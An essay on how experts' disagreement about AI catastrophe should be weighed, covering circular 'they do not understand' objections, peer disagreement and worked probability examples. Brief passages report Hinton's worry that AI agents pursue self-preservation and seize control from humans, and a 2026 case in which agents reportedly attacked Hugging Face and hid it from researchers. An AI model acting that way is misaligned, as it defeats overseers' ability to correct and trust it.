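# Judging expertise by agreement in debates about AI risk

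## What "they do not understand the problem" can mean

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could end in catastrophe. Their dispute centres on the claim that advanced AI built by present methods is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it (the catastrophe claim). The alarmed side considers this claim probable, or at least serious, and the dismissive side considers it negligible or confused. Both labels are neutral. Members of each side often answer a critic by saying that the critic does not understand the problem. This objection is sometimes sound, but it is empty when the speaker would accept only agreement as understanding. The tools for telling these cases apart come mostly from the epistemology of disagreement, the branch of philosophy concerned with what you should do with a belief when you learn that someone else rejects it.

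In an invented conversation, a machine-learning researcher with fifteen years in the field tells a colleague that she finds the catastrophe claim unconvincing, and he replies that she does not understand the problem. She might be missing something, so she asks what would show him that she did understand it. He says an accurate summary of the main arguments would not be enough, because people can recite arguments without feeling their force. Answering technical questions would not help either. When she asks what would, he says, "You would see how much danger we are in." By that test, she cannot show that she understands the problem unless she changes her mind, however much she reads.

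With the roles reversed, an engineer says that the risk keeps him awake, and a colleague tells him that he does not understand how these systems work. He offers to explain, in as much detail as she likes, how engineers train a language model. She declines, saying that plenty of people know the mathematics and still fall for science fiction, and that he would stop worrying if he really grasped what the systems are.

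In both conversations, the speaker's criterion of understanding (what they would accept as showing that a person understands the problem) is agreement with their own conclusion. A dissenter, meaning anyone on either side who rejects that conclusion, therefore cannot meet it.

### What the two sides disagree about

Two technical terms come up constantly in debates about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, defines alignment as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. It defines instrumental convergence as the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective.

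*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave in September 2026. Someone asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one works out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they would have a better world to live in, and drops the plan. Hinton accepts the most common objection to such stories, that a clever machine would know what we meant. He still worries because he thinks the danger comes from an AI's subgoals. A system trying to finish its task has reason to keep itself running, and often to take control away from humans, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

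Some arguments for alarm about AI do not depend on a machine slipping out of control. Michael Nielsen, of the Astera Institute, gave a talk in April 2025 on why well-informed people disagree so sharply about the risk (Nielsen 2025, *ASI existential risk*). He argued that the fundamental danger is that superhuman AI would help people find cheap and devastating technologies, whoever controlled the AI. He thinks many listeners reject the story of the rogue machine and wrongly suppose that they have dealt with the whole risk. So "the problem" in "they do not understand the problem" can refer to different things, and it is worth asking a speaker which one they mean.

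Highly qualified people stand on both sides. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the closest thing computer science has to a Nobel Prize, for their work on the technique behind today's AI. LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned, according to Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. One reason he gave in Seoul in October is that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

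A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and credences in AI catastrophe cover almost the whole scale. Field cites the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and LeCun at effectively zero. Hinton is somewhere between. According to 董's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (in Chinese), when the BBC asked him whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, he replied that 10% was not unreasonable, but that the risk is extremely hard to estimate. Someone with a credence of 10% does not think catastrophe is likely, but still belongs on the alarmed side because they take the claim seriously enough to act on it.

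Missing information does not explain the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun very well. Both have commented on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton said that the agents had worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they did from the researchers. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what people had asked, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed".

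Nielsen attributes such disagreements to sincere differences in people's underlying assumptions and in how easily simplified models and rough arguments convince them. He compares them to the early twentieth-century dispute over whether human emissions could warm the climate, in which the leading scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different toy models. Better models didn't arrive until the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks everyone is still relying on toy models of AI catastrophe.

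### A definition, a prediction and a diagnosis

When the colleague told the researcher that she did not understand, he could have meant at least three things, and different evidence would prove each one wrong.

He may mean it as a definition: to understand the problem is, among other things, to accept the catastrophe claim. No fact about the researcher can then count against him. Suppose she passes an examination that alarmed experts have set, or writes the best summary of their arguments in print. She still rejects the claim, so on his usage she still does not understand. (For the same reason her failure is no evidence for the claim, since every dissenter would fail whether the claim was true or false.)

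You can show that a definition is a bad one, though, and philosophers have done this with much simpler sentences. Some of them held that nobody grasps the concept *vixen* without assenting to the thought that vixens are female foxes. The paper *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes this as a strict understanding-assent link, on which, necessarily, a thinker understands if and only if she assents. Timothy Williamson argued against such links with examples. In one, a man believes that there are no foxes, and also that a sentence beginning with "every" is true only if the things it mentions exist. He therefore rejects "every vixen is a vixen", though he speaks English as well as his neighbours do. The same paper calls Williamson's argument "devastating" against strict links. If a person can understand a sentence about vixens and reject it, it is hard to see why the same would not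 be true of a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet.

A person can understand the argument for catastrophe and still reject its conclusion, because she can understand a premise and think it false. The argument's premises are in dispute, including how fast AI will improve and whether engineers can correct it along the way. The colleague could reply that someone who follows every line of a valid proof, accepts the premises and still rejects the conclusion has not understood it. That is true, but it doesn't apply to someone who rejects a premise.

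Perhaps he was predicting instead that people who study the arguments carefully end up accepting the claim. This could be true, and he could test it by defining careful study without reference to the conclusion, such as by hours of reading or a test on the arguments, and then checking what the readers believe. Since the prediction is about what mostly happens, a few well-read dissenters would not refute it, but a large share would. Field comes close to such a prediction when he suggests that experts' doubts about AI safety may stem more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. His evidence is that the least concerned people in his sample were also the least familiar with safety concepts. But he observed this pattern at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether reading makes people concerned or concern leads them to read.

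Faced with a counterexample, people tend to turn the prediction back into the definition. When the colleague meets a dissenter who has read everything, he may answer that she cannot have read it properly. If his only reason for saying so is her conclusion, he is no longer making a prediction.

Or he may have a particular mistake in mind: "You think a machine would have to hate us to be dangerous, but we only have to be in its way." This diagnosis can fail in several ways. She may never have believed that, or she may believe it and have a good defence of it. Or she may concede the point and remain as doubtful as before, because her view did not rest on the mistake.

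Both sides offer diagnoses, which move a debate forward even when they are wrong. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, offered one of Hinton in an interview with the French newspaper *Libération* (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). On Jordan's account, Hinton believes that we have figured out how the brain works, that we can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and that pooling what the copies learn would bring runaway growth and so superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. Hinton can reply that he holds no such theory, or defend any of the steps. He can also point out that Jordan's objection concerns whether anyone is about to build a very capable system, while his own carbon-dioxide argument concerns what such a system would do.

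Nielsen, who is himself worried, also thinks that some people don't understand the problem. He has met many dismissive people who never seriously tried to understand the best forms of the arguments they reject, which anyone can check by asking such a person to state them. But he doesn't say this of everyone who disagrees with him. He describes a long email exchange with an acquaintance he respects enormously, who thinks it extremely unlikely that nature holds some cheap recipe for ending humanity, while Nielsen thinks it likely. He attributes the difference to their backgrounds and experience, admits that neither of them can prove his hunch, and hopes that he is the one who is mistaken. The colleague in the invented conversation has no way to describe someone like this acquaintance.

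### Peers and discounts

How much a dissenter's opinion should move you depends largely on whether she is your peer, meaning someone about as likely as you to be right on the question, judged before you count the disagreement itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives an example. Danny and Janice did the same mathematics homework all through school. When their answers differed, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40%, and both were wrong 20%. The next time they differ, if neither was tired or rushed, Danny has no reason to favour his own answer. Peers need not match in every respect. One may know more while the other has spent longer on the question or is less biased, and these differences may cancel out.

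Hinton and LeCun have no track record of predicting AI catastrophes that could show whose judgment is better. People have to compare their background knowledge, time spent on the question, likely bias and similar factors, which often do not settle who is better placed to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that in such cases you should, plausibly, respond as you would to a peer.

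You may still have good reason to give someone's view less weight. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) imagines a weather forecaster who has plenty of meteorological information but is very drunk. He says you should trust her less than usual, but not simply ignore her. This is a fair discount because the reason for it could also apply to someone who agrees with you. The forecaster's drunkenness would count against her just as much if she had predicted the weather you expected.

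A circular discount gives a dissenter's view no weight because of a criterion that nobody who disagrees could meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a similar line of reasoning as an example of a mistake: I thought she was my peer, but she rejects the claim and I accept it, so she is not my peer after all. Elga points out that such reasoning could lead a man to think he is a better judge than his friend merely by noting where they disagreed and assuming that the friend had made most of the mistakes. Elga calls that absurd, and uses the absurdity to argue that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Other philosophers think that you may sometimes keep your belief when a peer rejects it. You can agree with them and still avoid the circular discount, because keeping your belief does not require you to deny that the other person is your peer.

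### Motives and credentials

Many poor replies to critics are not circular. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". Jordan told Cerf that the young employees who resign from AI companies know it will bring them attention, and that they claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options. The cofounder of an AI company told Nielsen that Hinton raises the alarm to get rich and famous as a speaker.

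Facts can answer all of these charges. Nielsen replies, about Hinton, that nobody gives up a chance at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in equity for some hundreds of thousands in speaking fees. Payroll records would show whether a given employee kept his options. Nielsen finds the same kind of story "too glib" when people tell it about the dismissive side, whose members may want money and power but have far more interest in staying alive. A charge about motive also isn't circular, because people who agree with you can have such motives too. LeCun has his own AI company, so suspicion of people with a stake in the matter applies to him as well.

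The same goes for demands for credentials. Jordan complains that many of the alarmed young staff "aren't really engineers" and come from philosophy or the humanities. From the alarmed side, Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, complains that AI researchers specialize in one branch of their subject, which does not make them experts on safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. Either complaint may be weak in a given case, but a critic can earn the missing qualification and still disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose list the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reproduces, counts both credentials and interests among the five kinds of evidence an outsider can use to identify an expert, along with the arguments themselves, the agreement of other experts, and track records.

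The demand should apply equally to both sides of the debate. Someone who discounts an alarmed philosopher because he is not an engineer should also discount a dismissive one. And if people add a new requirement each time a well-qualified dissenter meets the old one, they are in effect asking for agreement. Jordan complains that Hinton "has never created a company that offers real services for real people". That objection is fair if Jordan would also hold it against a dismissive professor who had never founded a company, but circular otherwise.

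## Why expertise defined by agreement is no evidence

Someone who discounts one critic in a circular way usually discounts others too. Once he has disqualified every dissenter, he can report that everyone who understands the problem agrees with him. This gives a listener no reason to change her mind about AI, even though it sounds like the consensus of a whole field.

The usual measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update on the evidence, you convert your credence in the claim to odds and multiply by this ratio. For example, a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so evidence with a ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, a credence of 75%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change your credence.

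Suppose an alarmed speaker hears a researcher reject the catastrophe claim. Because his criterion for understanding the problem is accepting the claim, he decides that she doesn't understand it, and he decides the same about every other dissenter. He then finds that everyone he counts as understanding the problem accepts the claim. He would have found the same if the claim were false, as long as anyone accepted it. The probability of unanimity was 1 either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

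The speaker may still be right that everyone who really understands AI accepts the catastrophe claim, but his count is no evidence that they do.

### Ten people, five of them removed

Suppose ten competent people each judge a claim. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. Each person accepts the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false, so one acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. One rejection has a ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.6, which exactly cancels an acceptance. The ratio for the whole group is 1.5 raised to the power of the number of acceptances minus the number of rejections.

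If the ten split five to five, the difference is zero and the ratio is 1, so a listener who began at 50% should stay at 50%. Suppose the speaker then starts removing dissenters because they "do not understand", and the listener mistakes those who remain for the whole group.

| Dissenters removed | Visible split | Apparent likelihood ratio | Listener's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 5 | 1 | 50% |
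| 1 | 5 to 4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 5 to 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 3 | 5 to 2 | 3.38 | 77% |
| 4 | 5 to 1 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 7.59 | 88% |

Nobody knows more about the claim in the last row than in the first. The fifth row may be more misleading than the sixth, because five against one looks like an honest count of a field with one contrarian.

A listener who knows how the speaker chose his experts, and that he started with ten people, can correct for the selection. All the evidence is in the original split, which she can work out from the number of people who remain. If five remain, the split was five to five, which happens about 20% of the time whether the claim is true or false, so she is back to a ratio of 1. If eight remain, the split was eight to two, and she should go to about 92%. If only three remain, it was three to seven, and she should drop to about 16%. In that last case the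 speaker could say, accurately by his own criterion, that all three people who understand the problem agree with him, and she should count this against his claim.

The illusion is stronger when the people are more reliable. If each of the ten were right 80% of the time, every acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 4, and removing four of the five dissenters would produce an apparent ratio of 256 and a credence above 99%. The illusion also grows with the size of the group. If a hundred people, each right 60% of the time, split fifty to fifty, removing four out of every five dissenters would produce an apparent ratio of 1.5 to the fortieth power, or about 11 million.

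Real experts' errors are correlated, because experts share teachers and read the same papers. Ten of their opinions are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent ones, and every ratio in the table shrinks towards 1. The listener's mistake is then smaller, but all of the change in her belief still comes from the removals.

Removing people from a count can be legitimate. Suppose four of the ten never read the arguments and answered by tossing a coin, and three of them rejected the claim while one accepted it. Removing these four is fair, even though one of them agreed with the claim. The split is then four to two, the ratio is 2.25, and a credence of 69% is correct.

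The speaker may reply that he reached 90% by studying the arguments, not by counting heads, and then concluded that the dissenters must have gone wrong somewhere. His 90% is then justified only if the arguments support it. But if he also cites the agreement of everyone who understands as further support, he counts the same arguments twice, because he used them to decide who understands. With the five survivors from the table, this would raise his odds from 9 to 1 to about 68 to 1, and his credence from 90% to nearly 99%, without any justification.

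### Both sides can make the same move

Suppose two speakers start with the same ten people, five of whom accept the catastrophe claim and five of whom reject it. The alarmed speaker excludes the five who reject it. The dismissive speaker excludes the five who accept it, on the grounds that nobody who takes the idea seriously could understand how these systems work. Each speaker now has five unanimous experts and an apparent likelihood ratio of 7.59 in favour of his view. If the procedure were sound, a listener who began at 50% could use it to reach 88% for the catastrophe claim and also 88% for its denial. These probabilities must add up to 100%, so the procedure is unsound, whoever is right about AI.

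This argument only needs the move to be available to both sides. It would hold even if one of them never used it.

Two sides can each say that the other doesn't understand without being equally credible. A geographer and a flat-earther can each say this about the shape of the earth, but the geographer can also point to the times of sunset in different cities, or to the earth's shadow on the moon, and the flat-earther can check these without first agreeing that the earth is round. If the accusation were all that either man had, a stranger would have no way to choose between them. In the debate about AI risk, either the alarmed side or the dismissive side is presumably much closer to the truth, but which one it is depends on facts about AI, and a speaker who wants to convince a stranger has to discuss those facts.

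### Older relatives of the move

"Understand" is a word of praise, and people can exploit such a word by keeping the praise while changing what the word applies to. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson named this a persuasive definition in 1938. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* quotes him as saying that such a definition makes a vague term more precise but leaves its emotive meaning much as it was, in order to redirect people's attitudes. In his example, two people are discussing a mutual friend. One says the friend lacks culture, citing defects in the friend's education, conversation and literary references. The other grants most of this but says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has in plenty. Someone who equates understanding AI with being alarmed about it likewise transfers the respect we feel for people who have mastered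 a subject to people who hold a certain opinion. But Stevenson's speaker only wants his companion to think better of their friend. He doesn't go on to cite cultured people as witnesses to some further fact, which is the step that creates the false evidence in the table.

The philosopher Antony Flew described a more closely related fallacy, "no true Scotsman". In the 1966 version, which doc.surf's *No true Scotsman* quotes, someone declares that no Scotsmen put sugar on their porridge. When he meets Scotsmen who do, he answers that they are not true Scotsmen, and his generalization is "transformed while you wait into an impotent tautology". The Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy* recounts Flew's later version, in which a newspaper reader is sure that no Scot would commit a certain crime until he reads about a Mr. Angus MacSporran in Aberdeen. Palomar College's *No True Scotsman*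 classes the fallacy as a kind of circularity, because the speaker rules out observable counterexamples merely by stipulation.

A colleague who tells a well-read dissenter that she can't have read the arguments properly is doing what Flew's patriot does when he says that no true Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. The patriot is only defending a claim about Scotsmen, and doesn't conclude that porridge is better without sugar. But people who say that everyone who understands AI is alarmed about it usually do want you to draw a conclusion about AI.

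Narrowing a class can also be sound. Love of All Wisdom (2014) points out that someone who says an animal is not truly a fish because it breathes with lungs reasons correctly, even though they use the same form of words as Flew's patriot. You can check whether an animal has lungs without knowing what the speaker hopes to prove about fish.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper was briefly a Marxist in 1919 and later volunteered in one of the psychologist Alfred Adler's clinics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he came to believe that the pioneers of psychoanalysis had framed their theories so that evidence could only confirm them, whereas Einstein's theory had implications that could have proved false. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper recalled that adherents of Marxism and psychoanalysis thought anyone who remained unconvinced was kept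 from seeing the truth by class interest or unanalysed repressions. Cornforth (1968), in *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society*, a Marxist reply to Popper, reports that he called Marxism "a reinforced dogmatism".

The speaker with the ten experts only drops his critics from the count, but Popper's believers treat each critic as further confirmation of their theory. Dissent would confirm the theory only if it were more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. But people also reject theories because the theories are false, so dissent is at least as likely when the theory is false. The believers do make a claim about the critic's life, though, which you could check. You could look into whether he has the class interest they attribute to him, and whether people with the same interest who accept the theory also reason badly.

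The last related case comes from physics, and it shows how honest people can end up reasoning in the same circle. The sociologist Harry Collins studied the early search for gravitational waves and found what he called the experimenters' regress. Franklin (1999) summarizes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a critique of Collins: a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus produces, and a good apparatus is one that produces the correct outcome. Feiten describes the case in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed that his detector, a large aluminium bar meant to vibrate when gravitational waves passed, was recording about seven peaks a day. Other physicists doubted this, partly because so much radiation would mean that the universe was burning itself up. Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none. Weber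 criticized all six, and his own critics found fault with five of them. To know which detectors worked, the physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, which was the question they had built the detectors to answer. The physicists Collins interviewed also judged each other's work by things like the size of the laboratory, the prestige of the university and the experimenter's nationality.

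In ordinary laboratory work, you know what result to expect, so getting it is a sensible sign that your equipment works. This test becomes circular only when the right result is unknown. In debates about AI catastrophe, nobody can look up the answer, and this may be why some people use the circular test without noticing. If you are used to fields where competent people converge on the right answer, you may well take a wrong-looking answer as a sign of incompetence.

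The physicists partly escaped this circularity by calibrating their instruments. Some of Weber's critics fed electrostatic pulses into their bars as stand-ins for gravitational waves and eventually persuaded him to do the same. The results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. By 1975 physicists had largely accepted that he was wrong, although Collins attributes much of this to one especially forceful publication. Calibration tests how a detector responds to a signal that nobody disputes. The equivalent for people would be to test them on questions whose answers are already known.

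Collins thinks calibration did not have to settle the matter, because Weber could have denied that an electrostatic pulse resembles a gravitational wave. An AI researcher could similarly object to being tested on short-term forecasts. Collins also says that Franklin misreads him, and that he never argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Because the physicists used unscientific criteria, Collins infers that no scientific ones were available. Feiten objects that they might have used both, or ignored the scientific ones. Even if Feiten is right, I think the case supports the modest conclusion that a test of competence cannot settle a dispute if passing it means getting the disputed result. The physicists made some progress when they tried another test.

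### Whether understanding ever requires assent

In some cases, disagreement does look like a failure to understand. Wikforss's *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* recounts two examples from the philosophers H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson. If a man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's Theory of Types, a piece of advanced logic, we won't believe him, but we would have to if the child came out and explained it. If he says that his neighbour's three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally, we conclude that he doesn't know what one of his words means.

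Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), denies that disagreement proves a lack of understanding even in the second case, where a man says that a three-year-old is an adult. The man might explain away the evidence with odd theories, such as that polluted local water slows people's development, or that many three-year-olds pretend to be eighteen so that they can vote. He would be foolish, but he would still know what "adult" means. Williamson makes the same point about an elementary logical truth with the example of a man who doubts that every vixen is a vixen.

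His best example is a real person. Modus ponens is the rule that lets you go from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", and many philosophers have thought that you cannot understand the word "if" without accepting it. The logician Vann McGee published purported counterexamples. University of Notre Dame's *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) reproduces one, about the 1980 American presidential election. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who knew the polls had good reason to believe two things:

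- If a Republican wins, then if it's not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson.
- A Republican will win.

It follows by modus ponens that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe that, because Carter would probably have won if Reagan had lost.

Most logicians think that modus ponens survives McGee's example, but McGee plainly knows what "if" means. Williamson takes such cases to count against the old picture, on which people who reject such basic truths could be "excluded from the discussion because they lack the linguistic competence" to take part. Logicians who disagree with McGee can't exclude him on those grounds, so they have to explain what is wrong with his example.

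In a passage quoted in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*, Williamson denies that McGee understands "if" only partly, as a layman does. He says McGee is an expert on conditionals who publishes in the best journals and defers to nobody about the word. McGee may lack some theoretical understanding of conditionals, as physicists may lack some theoretical understanding of neutrinos, but that is not incompetence. Williamson adds that a language would be a bad one if speakers had to give up a doubt to count as understanding it, since an innovative thinker may one day have intelligible reasons to question what now strikes everyone as obvious.

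Other philosophers have resisted Williamson's argument. Long Words Bother Me's post *Williamson on Conceptual Truth* (2006) objects that almost all of an earlier paper of his attacks a view that no contemporary philosopher known to the writer defends, that whoever understands a conceptual truth knows it. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, defends a more careful view. To understand "and", you must find certain inferences compelling when you consider them on their own, such as the one from "Mary ate the apple and the pear" to "Mary ate the apple", even if you reject them in the end. He imagines an expert, Vanna, who decides for theoretical reasons that the inference fails in some remote domain such as quantum mechanics. While she still finds it compelling, she understands "and" and is no counterexample to his view. If she came to see no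 plausibility in it at all, he would doubt that she still had the same concept as the rest of us.

Williamson thinks that she could stop feeling even the pull of the view she rejects and keep her understanding. She would still remember what the pull was like, expect other people to feel it, and be able to explain to them why she thinks they are mistaken. In a later answer he compares her to a novice in mathematics who gradually stops being tempted by a kind of mistake (Boghossian and Williamson 2020, *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again*). Boghossian objects that whether she still understands is the point in dispute.

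Wikforss agrees with Williamson that no single sentence can serve as a test of understanding, but thinks that understanding still depends on a person's beliefs taken together. If someone says he drinks orangutans for breakfast, he may work at a zoo and have odd habits, or a quack may have sold him a miracle cure. If there is no such explanation and the rest of what he says about orangutans is just as strange, he probably means orange juice.

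These philosophers disagree about "and" and "vixen", but none of their positions supports making agreement the test of understanding AI risk. Of the three, Boghossian defends the strongest link between understanding and agreement, but it covers only the most elementary inferences and allows an expert to reject even those. The catastrophe claim is much more like the remark about the child and Russell's logic, because we know what would make it true and disagree about whether it is.

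A person can also understand an argument and reject its conclusion because the argument is long. Suppose a case for catastrophe has six premises, and one reader gives each a probability of 90%, assuming the earlier ones hold. Her probability for all six is about 53%. Another reader gives each premise 70% and ends up at about 12%. Both think each premise is more likely true than not, and neither has misunderstood anything or made a logical mistake. (Either may raise the final figure if she thinks there are other routes to catastrophe.) Williamson distinguishes McGee's puzzle from cases where a speaker is just confident enough to accept each premise but not quite confident enough to accept the conclusion. These cases are a distraction for logicians, but long forecasts nearly always work this way.

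Boghossian's and Wikforss's replies do suggest some fair questions to ask a critic. Vanna could say that she completely understood why people were tempted by the inference. A critic of the catastrophe claim can likewise say that she sees why a system with a task would have reason to keep itself running, but expects engineers to notice and correct it. If she cannot see why anyone would worry about this, we have some reason to doubt that she has grasped the argument. Someone would fail Wikforss's test if he thought that programmers type in a language model's answers by hand and was wrong about most other things to do with these systems, but one eccentric opinion would not be enough. Neither test depends on what the person concludes, so a believer can fail too, for instance by being unable to imagine why anyone would expect engineers to correct a dangerous system in time.

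## When disagreement is a fair reason to doubt someone's competence

Sometimes all you know about a critic's thinking is that she rejects a claim you believe. It would be odd if this could never count against her. Elga trusts his local weather forecaster, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy.

A person's view of AI can count against her in the same way, though usually by much less, and only if you also become less confident in your own view.

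### What one denial should change

Suppose your credence in some claim, which could be the catastrophe claim or its opposite, is 0.90. You meet a researcher, and based on her background you think there is a 0.70 probability, which we'll call her rating, that she is competent on this question. Competent people are right about such questions 80% of the time, and everyone else is right half the time. She tells you that the claim is false.

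Of 1,000 situations like this one, the claim would be true in 900 and the researcher would be competent in 700. Across all 1,000, she would deny the claim in 332, which divide as follows.

| She denies the claim and is | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| competent | 126 | 56 | 182 |
| not competent | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Total | 261 | 71 | 332 |

You now know that you are in one of these 332 situations. She is competent in 182 of them, so her rating falls from 0.70 to about 0.55. The claim is true in 261 of them, so your credence falls from 0.90 to about 0.79.

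The circular discount lowers your rating of her competence but leaves your confidence in the claim unchanged. Both changes, however, depend on the assumption that competent people usually get such questions right. Given that assumption, her denial counts against her competence because you think the claim is true, but it also counts against the claim because she is probably competent. If competent people were right only half the time, her denial would be no evidence about her or the claim, and neither number would change. You could keep your 0.90 if you had been certain from the start that she did no better than chance, but then her denial could not have lowered your rating of her.

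If she had affirmed the claim, her rating would have risen to 0.78 and your credence to 0.96. If you accept these increases but refuse the corresponding decreases when she disagrees, you can work out before asking her anything that your credence will average about 0.94 afterwards. You could keep asking people this way and become more confident without learning anything. If you had good reason to expect a credence of 0.94 after the conversation, you should have held that credence already.

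How much you may lower your rating of her competence depends on how sure you are of the claim she denies. At a credence of 0.60, her denial lowers the rating only from 0.70 to 0.67. At 0.50, it doesn't lower the rating at all, because you have no opinion about which answer a competent person would give.

### Counting the same denial twice

A milder mistake, easy to make in good faith, is to count her denial twice. You lower her rating to 0.55 because of the denial, then use that lower rating to decide how much the denial should reduce your credence. The denial then counts for less than it should, and your credence ends near 0.82 instead of 0.79. The right rating to use is the one she had before she spoke.

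An error of 0.03 hardly matters, but the procedure has no stopping point. If you mark her down again for the same denial, her rating drops to 0.39 and your credence ends at 0.85. A third round takes her rating to 0.25 and your credence to 0.87. If you carry on, her rating approaches zero and your credence returns to 0.90, the value the circular discount would have given in one step.

The figure of 0.82 would be correct if her rating had fallen to 0.55 for another reason, such as finding out that she had only read newspaper summaries of the arguments. You would then weigh her denial at 0.55, and it would lower her rating further. The reason for each reduction matters more than the order of events.

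### Several dissenters

Suppose a second and then a third researcher with the same background also deny the claim, each having made up her mind independently. Each denial is about two and a half times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. Your credence falls from 0.90 to 0.79 after the first denial, 0.60 after the second and 0.38 after the third, so you should now think the claim is more likely false than true.

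The researchers' ratings also change as more of them disagree with you. The first researcher's rating fell to 0.55 when she was alone. When the second agrees with her, both are rated about 0.60, and after the third, all three are at about 0.67. A fourth would bring them all to 0.73, higher than the 0.70 they began with. The disagreement that seemed to count against the first researcher is mostly evidence against your claim. Someone who discounts each dissenter separately misses this because he judges the fourth with the same 0.90 confidence in the claim that he had when he judged the first.

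These figures depend heavily on how independent the researchers are. If the second and third always repeat the first, three denials are no more evidence than one, and your credence should stay at 0.79. If you think there is an even chance that they are only repeating her, your credence after all three denials should be about 0.73, much closer to 0.79 than to 0.38.

Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010) gives an example from philosophy. G. A. Cohen noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation nearly all accepted a distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it, as Harvard's leading philosopher did. Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. Kelly argues that when a pupil follows a teacher, the pupil's opinion adds nothing to the teacher's, though the pupil may be more reliable copying a good teacher than thinking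 for himself. The same is true of two people who have had no contact, if you know in advance that they will respond to the evidence in the same way.

Agreement about AI is also weaker evidence when the people who agree with you share sources. If your 0.90 confidence rests partly on the agreement of five friends who all learned the arguments from one essay, it was too high even before anyone disagreed.

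### Where your own confidence may come from

The calculation began with a credence of 0.90 without considering where that credence came from, which is what philosophers who study disagreement mostly argue about. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen (2011) proposes a rule he calls Independence. When you assess how far to trust another person's belief, in order to decide whether to change your own, you must not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own belief. The rule is meant to block the argument that since the claim is true, anyone who denies it is wrong, and so their denial is no reason for doubt, which would let a layman dismiss any number of experts.

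Christensen's standard case is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out their shares, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first friend can't argue that the answer is $43, so the second must have made a mistake. Most philosophers, including many who reject Christensen's rule, agree that the first friend should become much less confident in his answer.

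Whether the 0.90 in the example satisfies the rule depends on its source. If you have been right about nine in ten questions of this kind, you may use that record against the researcher, because it does not depend on the arguments she disputes. If the 0.90 only reflects how convincing you find those arguments, the rule requires you to put them aside and ask how likely each of you was to get the answer right. If you can then say only that you are as likely to be competent as she is, each of you had a 71% chance of being right. Your credence should fall to 0.50, and your ratings of her and of yourself should both fall from 0.70 to 0.64.

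Elga reaches a similar result with horse races. You and a friend judge a series of races without learning the results, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. Suppose it is reasonable to be 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy of them, and you would be very sure that you were the better judge. But you have only compared her answers with yours, which Elga says is no evidence that you are the better judge, even if you are. He likens it to confirming that your colour vision works by looking at a wall, seeing red, and concluding that you saw correctly.

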